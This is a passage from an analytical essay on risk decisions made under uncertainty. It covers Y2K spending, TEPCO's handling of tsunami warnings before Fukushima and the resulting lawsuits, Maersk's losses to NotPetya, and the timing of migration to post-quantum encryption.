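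Countries that spent little may also have benefited from repairs elsewhere. An Italian company that used American software could receive the corrected version without paying for the work. Quiggin replies that this contradicts the official claim that every organisation had to check vast numbers of its own devices, and asks why Australia did not copy the Italians. His reply supports one country waiting for corrections made elsewhere, but it does not show that the original repairs were unnecessary, because somebody had to correct the software before others could use it.

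Small businesses may also have had more faults than anyone counted. The US president's council on the problem said that firms rarely report faults they fix quickly. In surveys before the new year, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already experienced a fault, almost always without the public noticing. Quiggin uses this evidence against the council, arguing that it shows small businesses could fix most faults after they appeared.

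A more important limit of the comparison is that Italy did repair its critical systems, even if critics thought it had done so badly. Quiggin's evidence so far as it goes compares limited repairs with comprehensive ones, and cannot show what would have happened if banks, power companies and telephone networks had done nothing. Small businesses cannot stand in for these institutions, because a shop can write receipts by hand for a day but a bank cannot easily process a million payments that way.

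Quiggin also argues that leaders could have known better in time. He had made a similar case in newspaper articles before the date, so his criticism is not based only on hindsight. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultants Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

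That estimate is too confident. The remaining systems were not necessarily safe just because no failures had been found among those that had already reached the new date, and many organisations had repaired theirs by then. But a quiet 1999 was good evidence against the most frightening forecasts. It gave boards a reason to concentrate on critical systems and leave minor ones alone, as Quiggin recommends. The Sheffield error suggests that before leaving a system alone, boards should also be sure that staff could notice a fault before it did serious harm.

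Neither side can show how much of the money was well spent, because hardly anyone tried to measure it. Australia's 17-page official review of the programme did not compare costs with benefits. Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, declared within a week of the new year that the benefits had exceeded the costs. Quiggin accepts that the work brought some side benefits but thinks they were too small to justify it.

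### Was acting early right?

People who called for action in these cases compared the cost of protection with a catastrophe and said that there was no time to wait. They were partly right about the time. Laboratories needed years to build a bomb, manufacturers needed eggs, and programmers could not repair millions of lines of code in a week. But urgency about one step tended to become urgency about everything. Leaders also continued after receiving evidence that the threat was smaller than they had feared:

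| | Evidence against the threat | What leaders did next |
|---|---|---|
| German bomb | By the end of 1943, British intelligence saw no large-scale German effort | Continued, and used the bombs against Japan |
| Swine influenza | By October 1976, no second outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix | Began mass vaccination |
| Year 2000 problem | During 1999, no critical system failed | Continued with comprehensive repairs |

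None of this evidence was conclusive, and leaders could always find a reason to distrust it. Leaders had not decided beforehand what evidence would be enough. The scientists, health officials and consultants who judged the evidence often had a professional or financial interest in the work, even when their fears were sincere.

The easiest decisions to defend are the limited ones: a $6,000 grant for experiments, the manufacture of a vaccine, and repairs to a bank's payment system. Each was cheap compared with the possible loss and left leaders better able to act if the danger grew. The expansion of the bomb project in 1941 was expensive, but it is also defensible because the British plans had made the danger more credible and leaders could not have made up for a late start.

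None of the three cases proves that early action prevented a catastrophe. Germany never built the atomic bomb that the American one was meant to deter, and the pandemic that the vaccine was meant to stop never came. Repairs before 2000 probably prevented serious failures in some critical systems, but nobody knows how many, and Quiggin's comparisons suggest that much of the remaining work was unnecessary.

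## Two cases in which leaders deferred protection

People inside the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) and the Danish shipping company Maersk pointed out serious weaknesses that neither company had corrected when disaster struck. People who know about the losses now tend to judge the leaders who waited more harshly, which is an example of outcome bias.

### An estimate of 15.7 metres

TEPCO designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of about 3 metres, using waves that had crossed the Pacific after an earthquake in Chile. It revised the figure as methods improved. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) lists the main estimates, all measured from a standard local sea level:

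| Year | Basis | Estimated height | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m | Raised some seawater pumps |
| 2008 | A magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the plant | Waves up to 10.2 m, running up to 15.7 m on land | Asked for more study |
| 2008 | A model of the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | Up to 9.2 m | Asked for more study |
| 2009 | The society's method with newer data | 6.1 m | Raised pumps again |

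The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above that sea level, so a 15.7-metre flood would reach the buildings that housed the emergency power supply.

The 15.7-metre estimate relied on a 2002 forecast by the government's earthquake research body, which said such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's Pacific coast. The forecast put the chance of one at about 20 per cent in 30 years, according to *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a statement by Greens Japan, a political party that blames the executives. That figure covered a long stretch of coast, not just Fukushima.

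TEPCO staff later gave the National Research Council their reasons for not building defences immediately. They said that nobody had recorded a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that the source of the 869 tsunami was still unclear, and that neither the engineers' society nor government agencies believed a large tsunami could start there. The last claim is hard to accept as it stands, because a government body issued the 2002 forecast.

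No earthquake of magnitude 9 or more had been recorded off Fukushima, but the count was zero only because it was limited to that area. The Japan Trench is a subduction zone, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another, and such zones had produced four earthquakes of that size worldwide in the previous century.

In 2009 TEPCO and other nuclear operators asked the engineers' society to review its method. They expected a new version in 2013, and would then have needed more time to apply it and build any defences. If one in four of the forecast earthquakes would have flooded the plant, the chance of a flood was about 1 in 540 each year, or about 0.7 per cent over the four years to 2013. The plant would probably not have flooded while TEPCO waited. But if a flood would cost 13.3 trillion yen, the damages that a court later set, the expected loss from four unprotected years was nearly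 100 billion yen. That would have justified spending a lot on temporary protection, although in 2009 nobody had worked out how large the loss would be.

TEPCO could have added temporary protection without building a sea wall. The National Research Council suggests that the company could have sealed the entrances to buildings, raised the generators and batteries, or put spare equipment on higher ground. The council warns that these measures might not have been enough, but they might have reduced the damage and given workers more time to restore power.

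TEPCO was willing to pay for other kinds of safety. After an earthquake affected another of its plants in 2007, it installed an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi and a fire-fighting system that could also pump water into the reactors. Both helped in 2011. The National Research Council found the lack of urgency about tsunamis "puzzling" by comparison. One likely explanation is that TEPCO had just experienced a damaging earthquake but knew of the tsunami threat only from a calculation.

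On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into the plant. TEPCO measured water heights of 11.5 to 15.5 metres around reactors 1 to 4. The flooding knocked out nearly all the backup power, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

The close match between the 2008 estimate of 15.7 metres and the actual height of 15.5 metres was partly luck. TEPCO's analysts had assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, and the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck released about 16 times as much energy.

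### What the parliamentary inquiry found

Japan's parliament appointed a commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident and gave it the power to demand documents. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) calls the accident "manmade". The commission found that TEPCO and the nuclear regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

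The commission gave several reasons why this knowledge led to no action. The regulator did not publish its evaluations of the plant's tsunami defences or keep records of them, so outsiders could not challenge them. It also accepted the engineers' method without checking it, although power companies had been improperly involved in choosing that method. TEPCO used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was unlikely, while also arguing that probability calculations were too uncertain to guide safety decisions.

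According to the commission, TEPCO saw a tsunami mainly as a threat to its own operations. It asked whether the issue might force it to shut down reactors or weaken its position in lawsuits. New defences could have done both by suggesting that the old ones were inadequate, while more study carried no such risk.

The evidence that TEPCO used probability selectively would be damaging even if no tsunami had come. The commission's standard for good management is less convincing. The commission says that companies should act on any risk with an "undeniable probability", even before scientists have confirmed the details. Almost no risk can be ruled out entirely, so this standard comes close to what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument.

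The commission's chairman also blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience". But the Onagawa nuclear plant, run by another Japanese company, was closer to the earthquake and shut down safely. The main part of the plant stood above the 13-metre tsunami that reached it. The comparison suggests that national culture is an incomplete explanation, though it does not show that Onagawa's managers were better at heeding warnings.

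One of the commission's examples concerns a different threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government ordered nuclear plants to take extra security measures. The commission thinks these measures might have prevented the accident, but Japan's regulator did not pass them on to TEPCO. TEPCO could have adopted them without settling the argument about earthquakes off Fukushima.

### How the courts treated foreseeability

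Forty-eight shareholders sued former TEPCO executives on the company's behalf. They argued that the executives could have prevented the disaster, for example by putting an emergency power source on higher ground. The executives replied that the risk was unpredictable and the studies were not credible (Taipei Times, 2025).

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. According to Fortune (2022), the judge found that they had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami. The court treated the 2002 forecast as sound enough to require action.

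The Tokyo High Court reversed this on 6 June 2025. It held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, because the experts' long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures (Associated Press, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, via MarketBeat). The court also dismissed an enlarged claim for 23.4 trillion yen, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan. Greens Japan quotes the court as saying the executives should still bear a heavy social responsibility. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

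Both courts had the same forecast and 15.7-metre estimate but disagreed about how reliable a warning must be before directors have a legal duty to act on it.

In the criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives of negligence in 2019, finding that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* reports that the High Court agreed. The Supreme Court finalized two of the acquittals on 5 March 2025, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died.

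When evacuees sued the government, judges could avoid deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable, and the Tokyo High Court reached the same conclusion in January 2024. According to a summary from the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, the High Court found no proof that an order to TEPCO would have prevented the accident, whether or not the minister could have foreseen the tsunami. Defences built for the forecast earthquake might have failed against the much larger one that came.

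The Supreme Court made that judgment and seven others final on 22 January 2026, according to a list from Japan's science ministry (MEXT (2026), *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧*). On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court again cleared the state, but ordered TEPCO to pay a total of about 90 million yen to some of the 221 evacuees who had sued (张 (2026), *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). The company can owe money even though its executives do not, because Japanese law holds nuclear operators liable for damage without proof of fault.

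Under the current rulings, a Japanese director who responds to a disputed forecast by asking for more study seems to face little personal legal risk. By contrast, Quiggin wrote that American managers before 2000 feared lawsuits if they left old software alone. But the Japanese judges were deciding who was liable, so their rulings don't show whether asking for more study was wise.

### Maersk and NotPetya

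In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya disabled hundreds of companies within hours. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that attackers identified by US intelligence as Russian hid the software in updates to M.E.Doc, a program that about 80 per cent of businesses in Ukraine used to pay their taxes. Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa.

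NotPetya then spread by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed in newer versions, and by collecting passwords from the memory of infected computers to log in to others. A single machine without the fix could therefore endanger machines that Maersk had updated. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have helped because nobody could recover the data.

Maersk's network had few internal barriers, so the infection spread through it from Ukraine to the rest of the world in minutes. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the whole network. The attack paralysed 17 of the company's 76 ports and shut down its booking system, so employees took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail.

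About 150 servers, called domain controllers, stored the map of Maersk's network and the list of who could use what. Maersk had set them up as backups for one another, which would have worked if only a few had failed, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Its connection was too slow to send the data to Britain, so employees carried the data there by way of Nigeria.

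Fukushima Daiichi had a similar weakness, because the tsunami could reach almost all of its emergency generators and electrical switching equipment at the same time. A board can ask whether one event could destroy every backup without knowing the probability of an attack or a flood.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, has confirmed some of this. He said the company had been "basically average" at cyber security and had rebuilt its systems in ten days (ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). He put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

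The most quoted part of the story has weaker support. Steinberg and colleagues report that IT managers had warned about old software and the lack of internal barriers, and that staff had planned and budgeted a security redesign of the global network. The work never started, supposedly because it was not among the performance targets that determined senior IT managers' pay. Their source for this is Andy Greenberg, a *WIRED* journalist who spoke to people who had worked there. Some staff also suspected that the official estimate of the loss was too low.

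The story about targets is plausible, but people who had wanted the redesign had a reason to remember it as the measure that would have saved the company. Pay also may not have been the deciding factor. Managers may have been short of staff, or reluctant to interrupt systems that ran ports around the clock. If Maersk had paid them for completing the redesign, they might have done it sooner, or done only the minimum needed to earn the bonus.

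If Maersk was "average," as Snabe said, a comparison with competitors would have given it little cause for alarm, which is worrying for boards that rely on peer benchmarks. The attack also cost the drug company Merck $870 million and the delivery company FedEx about $400 million. Asking who would want to attack a shipping company would not have helped either, because the attackers were targeting Ukraine and companies that did business there.

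Afterwards, Maersk approved nearly every security feature its IT staff requested. In 2019 its chief information security officer, Andy Powell, said that "you will not stop every attack" and that companies had to develop their ability to respond (Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*).

### Were these predictable surprises?

In their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*, Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins describe crises that leaders could have avoided. In each case, at least some people know about a problem that is getting worse and will probably become a crisis eventually, but leaders do not give it enough priority to prevent the damage. Prevention usually costs money now, while the benefits come later, and it may hurt people who benefit from leaving things alone.

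| Condition | Fukushima | Maersk |
|---|---|---|
| Some people knew | Yes. TEPCO's own analysts produced the estimate | Probably. Staff say that they warned managers |
| The problem was getting worse | Uncertain. The evidence was growing, but perhaps not the danger | Yes. Hackers had leaked a powerful tool in April 2017 |
| A crisis was likely eventually | Disputed | Likely for some serious attack, less clearly for one this large |
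| Leaders responded too slowly | Yes | Yes, if the staff's account is right |

Maersk fits better, partly because there was a recent precedent. In May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry disrupted FedEx and Britain's National Health Service using the same Windows flaw that NotPetya used a month later. But that warning left Maersk too little time to redesign a global network.

Whether the danger at Fukushima was rising depends on how regular tsunamis are. Geologists suggested in 2001 that very large ones struck that coast every 800 to 1,100 years. By 2008 it had been 1,139 years since the last one, so if the intervals were regular, the danger was rising. If such tsunamis strike at random, the danger was no higher in 2008 than in 1908.

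The condition that a crisis is likely "eventually" is too easy to meet because it has no time limit. After a disaster, almost anyone can argue that it was bound to happen. The idea is more useful for explaining why a company delays. At TEPCO, new defences would have hurt the people who had to approve them. At Maersk, the managers responsible for the redesign had little to gain from it, if the staff were right. A board can look for both problems before it knows whether a warning is true.

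### The warnings that nobody records

The Fukushima commission spent more than 900 hours on hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. Nobody holds an inquiry like that into a company that ignored a warning and came to no harm. Such a company belongs in the cell of the earlier table of errors where the leader waited and nothing happened, and cases in that cell leave almost no record.

This creates a selection problem. Suppose that security managers at 1,000 companies each give their board ten warnings of a severe threat. Over the next decade, 20 of the companies suffer a disaster, and investigators find that someone had warned the board about 19 of these disasters. A reader of the 20 case histories would learn that 95 per cent of the disasters had followed a warning. But only 19 of the 10,000 warnings, about 1 in 526, came true.

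Famous failures can reveal only the first figure, but a board needs the second to decide how seriously to take a warning. A warning can justify some spending even when the rate is low. At 1 in 526, a company facing a £100 million loss could justify spending up to about £190,000 on protection that worked completely. It could not justify £10 million unless it had a reason to think this warning was more reliable than most.

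Other nuclear operators in Japan responded to new tsunami research much as TEPCO did, by asking for more study, but few people remember their decisions. Companies with networks as open as Maersk's escaped NotPetya if they had no connection to Ukraine. Even the record of failures is incomplete. Powell estimated that NotPetya had damaged about 600 companies, and Dark Reading reports that some had suffered as badly as Maersk, or worse, without revealing it.

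Researchers could avoid the problem by starting with the warnings instead of the disasters. An insurer or regulator could record every severe threat that a large group of boards heard about in one year, the cost of protection, and what each board decided, then follow all the threats for ten years. Ten years is too short to study tsunamis that may be a thousand years apart, but long enough to learn something about warnings of computer attacks.

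## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Governments are warning almost every kind of organisation that a future quantum computer could read their encrypted data. Nobody knows yet whether or when that will happen, so outcome bias cannot affect judgements of how leaders are responding.

### What the machine would do

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main types, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who could work out the primes from the product could read the messages. In the common version, RSA-2048, the product has up to 617 digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). The other main type, elliptic-curve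 encryption, relies on a different problem, but the same kind of quantum computer would break both.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to recover the primes by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, his method divides the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15 and keeps the remainders, which run 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number of steps gives 2², or 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need one more easy step at the end. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find it.

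No quantum computer that can break today's encryption is known to exist. Breaking the encryption would take more than a thousand reliable quantum bits, or qubits, and qubits make so many errors that engineers may need hundreds of them to get one reliable qubit.

Some of the harm could start earlier, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it once a capable quantum computer exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) states that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. A patient's genetic record will still be valuable by then, while a stolen card number that expires in three years will probably be worthless.

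Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which prove, for example, that a software update came from its maker. An attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could forge them. Forgery cannot begin until that computer exists, so a company can replace its signatures later than its encryption, unless it sells equipment that will check signatures for 20 years and cannot be updated.

### Mosca's inequality

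Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, reduced the timing problem to three periods:

- x is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- y is the number of years the company needs to replace its encryption.
- z is the number of years until the machine arrives.

The company will go on using the old encryption until year y. An attacker can copy data on the last day before the switch, and that data must stay secret until year x + y. If the machine arrives before then, the attacker can read something that is still secret. The company should therefore act if

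x + y > z

and it will be exposed for x + y − z years.

Suppose that a company's data must stay secret for ten years, replacing its encryption takes seven, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is nine years away. For eight years, from year 9 to year 17, an attacker who has copied the data will be able to read information that should still be secret. Even if the company could replace all its encryption today, data copied yesterday would be exposed for a year.

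Now suppose that the machine arrives at the end of 2029, three years from now:

| Years secret (x) | Years to replace (y) | Years to machine (z) | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

In the second row, the company could have avoided all exposure only by finishing by the end of 2019, almost five years before the first official replacements existed. A board in that position can no longer protect everything, so it can learn more by applying the rule to one system at a time than from the single answer "act". The third row shows what happens if the company moves its most sensitive link first and finishes that part in a year. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) describes official US guidance that likewise helps federal agencies decide which sensitive systems to convert first.

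Mosca's rule treats z, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, as known, although specialists dispute it more than any other number in the rule. The rule also assumes that an attacker has copied the data, will keep it for years and will get access to a quantum computer. Farkas describes a study that estimated that breaking one RSA-2048 key would take three days. At that speed, one machine could break about 120 keys a year, and its owner would probably decrypt foreign governments' messages before a supermarket's emails. The rule also leaves out money, so it can show that a company will be exposed, but not that its secrets are worth the cost of protecting them.

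### Why the deadlines moved

Researchers have repeatedly lowered their estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. By 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, had cut the estimate to under a million qubits, though the attack would take up to a week. The reduction came from better methods, so the danger grew even where hardware had not improved. PwC's *AI is accelerating arrival of Q-Day* (2026) argues that AI is helping to lower the requirement further, but PwC sells advice on the subject.

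Specialists are far from certain that a quantum computer able to break current encryption is close. In a 2024 survey of 32 of them, the average estimate of the chance of one within ten years was 19 to 34 per cent, depending on how the probability bands they ticked are read. Mosca helped to write the survey and also co-founded a company that sells protection against quantum attacks. If these estimates are right, a company whose x and y add up to ten years faced roughly a one-in-four chance of some exposure, so the rule gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

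Until recently, companies had good reason to wait because they had no agreed replacement to install. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for new methods in 2016 and published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Governments then began to set dates for the switch. The table combines dates from *87% of Organizations Are Pursuing PQC. Only 7% Have Deployed It* (Ivezic, 2026) with British dates from *Fujitsu Surveyed 300 Executives. Cryptography Finished Last* (Ivezic, 2026).

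| Who set the date | What must happen | By |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Organisations find out where they use vulnerable encryption | 2028 |
| Google | The company converts its own systems | 2029 |
| EU | Member states convert high-risk uses | 2030 |
| US | Federal agencies replace the methods that set up secret keys | End of 2030 |
| US | Federal agencies replace digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| UK | Organisations convert their highest-priority systems | 2031 |
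| UK | Organisations finish | 2035 |

Google's 2029 date is a target for its own work, not a forecast of when the machine will arrive. The British and European dates are guidance, while the American ones come from an executive order of June 2026, which also directs officials to require many federal contractors to comply by 2030. The previous federal deadline was 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). NIST published its final transition plan in October. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030, which means people may still use them at their own risk.

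Marin Ivezic, a consultant who sells help with replacing encryption, argues that boards should follow regulators' deadlines instead of guessing when a quantum computer will be able to break it. This is sensible for a company with a legal deadline, because it can approve a budget without first predicting when that computer will arrive. But regulators chose their dates using the same uncertain estimates, so the deadlines are not further evidence that such a computer is near.

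### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to new encryption, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. This latest reason to hurry may be unrelated to quantum computers. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

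Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies plan to convert their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but agreed that it posed no immediate threat.

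None of them has said publicly which methods are weak. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, infers that the most widely used elliptic curves are probably affected and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He reasons that a new quantum attack would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum computers, and the agencies mentioned none. Nobody has confirmed his inference. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. They spoke before the companies' statement, but the two accounts can both be true, since a real mathematical weakness may still be far from a usable attack.

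If Valsorda is right, z should stand for the years until any practical attack, and boards that judged the danger by progress in quantum hardware were considering only part of it. Companies that had already switched because of quantum computers would be protected even if the attack didn't use one. Morgan Stanley's evacuation drills similarly helped in an attack that nobody had planned for.

Directors cannot examine the evidence for this warning. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that the most useful technical information has come from the NSA, an agency many cryptographers distrust. Directors can at least look at what the informed parties are doing with their own systems. Eight technology companies endorsed the official advice on the day it appeared, but that took little effort. Anthropic and OpenAI's decision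 to bring forward years of work is better evidence because it is expensive. Both companies benefit when people think their models are powerful, but they could have had that publicity without doing the work.

### What leaders believe and what they have done

Three surveys published in 2026 found far more concern than completed work. They asked different people about different things:

| Sponsor | Who answered | Expectation or plan | Progress |
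|---|---|---|---|
| Bain | IT and security executives | 70% expect the risk to materialise within five years | 9% have a defined roadmap, and 30% have done nothing |
| DigiCert | 1,001 IT and security decision-makers in the US, UK and Australia | 87% are planning, testing or carrying out projects | 7% have converted more than half of their certificates |
| Fujitsu | 300 senior executives in six countries | 96% expect quantum computing to benefit their organisation at some point | 29% are adjusting their security, and 67% are in a wait-and-see position |

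Bain's *Execs Aren't Prepared for the Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Risks They Know Are Coming* (2026) presents its result as a failure to act on a known danger. The executives were much more pessimistic than the specialists in the 2024 survey, who saw at most about a one-in-three chance of a quantum computer that could break encryption within ten years. Executives who believed their encryption would fail within five years would surely have done more. Perhaps they meant only that the risk would start to matter by then, or were repeating what vendors had told them. About half of the organisations in PwC's survey had not started preparing either.

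Bain also found that nearly three-quarters of security leaders were waiting for suppliers to act. This is partly unavoidable, since a retailer cannot rewrite the encryption in software it buys. But it can list where it uses encryption and ask each supplier when its replacement will be ready. Fewer than 40 per cent of large companies had made a thorough list.

In DigiCert's survey, 26 per cent of respondents named the complexity of old systems as their biggest obstacle, 19 per cent named budgets and only 8 per cent named a lack of support from executives. Ivezic concludes that leaders no longer need persuading and that the problem is now getting the work done. That goes a little too far, because an executive who doubts the threat can turn down a budget without saying why, and a manager answering the survey will then name budgets as the obstacle.

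The 7 per cent figure was up from 5 per cent a year earlier. If the two samples were about the same size, much of that rise could be due to chance.

Fujitsu's 67 per cent is the weakest evidence about encryption because the survey measured readiness for quantum computing in general, including whether companies sent people to conferences or recruited specialists. A company could reasonably replace its encryption now while waiting to see whether quantum computers will help its business. In the slower-moving group, 17 per cent were doing the security work. The 29 per cent figure is more relevant, and was the lowest of the ten activities in the survey. Ivezic suspects that companies classify the security work as innovation, where it competes with AI for money. Of the executives surveyed, 63 per cent said their organisation diverted attention or investment from quantum computing to nearer-term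 technologies such as AI.

Bain sells advice, DigiCert sells certificates and Fujitsu builds quantum computers, so all three sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. Fujitsu's interest probably influenced its findings less than the others' did, since it chose not to frighten readers by predicting when a quantum computer that can break encryption will arrive.

### What measurements of internet traffic show

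Measured use of post-quantum encryption looks much better than the survey results. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, found this encryption in just under 2 per cent of the connections it measured in March 2024. By late October 2025, it found it in more than half of the traffic from people rather than automated programs. Cloudflare counted slightly different things in the two measurements, but that cannot explain such a large rise.

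Hardly any users did anything to switch to the new encryption method. Google turned it on by default in desktop Chrome in April 2024, and Cloudflare had already done so for the sites it serves. Cloudflare's field technology chief told Caballar (2026) that about a quarter of the internet flows through the company's network. The article, *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*, appeared on the website of IBM, which builds quantum computers. When a large browser and a large network both switch, a bakery's website can gain protection before its owner has heard of the threat.

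DigiCert's respondents could still be right, because the traffic figures cover how connections agree on a secret key, whereas DigiCert asked about certificates, which use signatures to prove that a website is genuine. According to Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026), the research organisation MITRE found that products with the new key methods were already shipping while signatures lagged behind. A company can therefore have no converted certificates and still protect its website visitors against someone who copies their data to decrypt later.

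The measurements also do not cover connections beyond Cloudflare's network, such as those from Cloudflare to a company's own servers, inside a factory, or between a bank's branches. Much of the equipment on these connections will change only when its owner pays for the work, so a board that cites the traffic figures as proof of its company's readiness could be badly mistaken.

### How far the year 2000 comparison holds

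The year 2000 repairs are a useful precedent for planning the replacement of encryption, but they are less useful for judging its timing and results.

| | Year 2000 fault | Quantum attack |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Everyone knew it | Nobody knows it |
| Rehearsal | Staff could set a clock forward and watch what failed | Staff can test the new software but not the attack |
| Late repair | Worked from the day staff finished it | Cannot protect data that someone has already copied |
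| Failure | Usually visible, sometimes after a delay | An attacker can read copied data without the owner knowing |
| End | Most of the danger had passed within months | Attacks may keep improving for decades |

Regulators have tried to recreate the pressure of a fixed date by setting deadlines, but governments can change legal deadlines, as the US did when it moved its deadline from 2035 to 2030. A board that expects the next change to be a postponement has a reason to wait.

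Many small organisations came through the year 2000 without trouble by using corrected software or fixing faults as they appeared. Using corrected software works for encryption too, as the baker's website shows. Fixing faults as they appear would work for some digital signatures, since a company could stop accepting the old kind once somebody forged one. It would not work for medical records copied in 2026, because later fixes would not protect the copies already taken.

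The industry's replacement of SHA-1, a method that certificates once relied on, is a closer match for the work of replacing encryption. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that it would phase SHA-1 out, and the main browsers had stopped trusting it in certificates by early 2017. Researchers from Google and a Dutch institute demonstrated a practical attack that February. Ivezic recalls that companies that started in 2014 finished calmly, while those that spent two years debating whether the attack was possible had to rush, though he gives no figures. Even with browsers setting a deadline, removing one method from one kind of certificate took more than three years. A company that expects to replace all its public-key encryption in three years should ask why it expects a larger job to take less time.

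### Should companies wait?

Sceptics can point out how small today's machines are. Fujitsu plans a 1,000-qubit machine this year and more than 10,000 qubits by 2030, while Gidney's 2025 estimate of the number needed to break encryption was a little under a million. If better methods cut that requirement twentyfold again, to about 50,000, Fujitsu's 2030 machine would still be about five times too small. The comparison is rough, because qubit counts don't measure error rates and other builders may move faster. Still, a machine able to break encryption in 2029 would require progress well beyond Fujitsu's plans.

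They can also argue that a company that replaces its encryption early may have to replace it again. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and said it was now somewhat less confident in them over the long run.

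Outside cryptographers who examined the new attack still advise companies to continue replacing their encryption. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group calculates that using the attack against the two standards would take vastly more computation than attacks already known, which are far out of reach. Breaking today's encryption would take far smaller quantum computers than breaking the new standards. The group expects researchers to improve the attack, so it recommends systems that let a company swap one method for another quickly. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker must break both. However, the hybrid that browsers commonly use pairs ML-KEM with one of the elliptic curves Valsorda suspects, so the curve may offer less protection than the hybrid's designers intended.

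The value of waiting depends on getting a warning in time, and a government with a quantum computer that could break encryption would have good reason to hide it. Britain kept its wartime reading of German ciphers secret until the 1970s. Waiting also does nothing to protect data that attackers are copying now to decrypt later. But a company with few long-lived secrets takes little risk by letting its suppliers upgrade its encryption when they next replace its equipment, and it can spend the money on defences against criminals who are attacking now.

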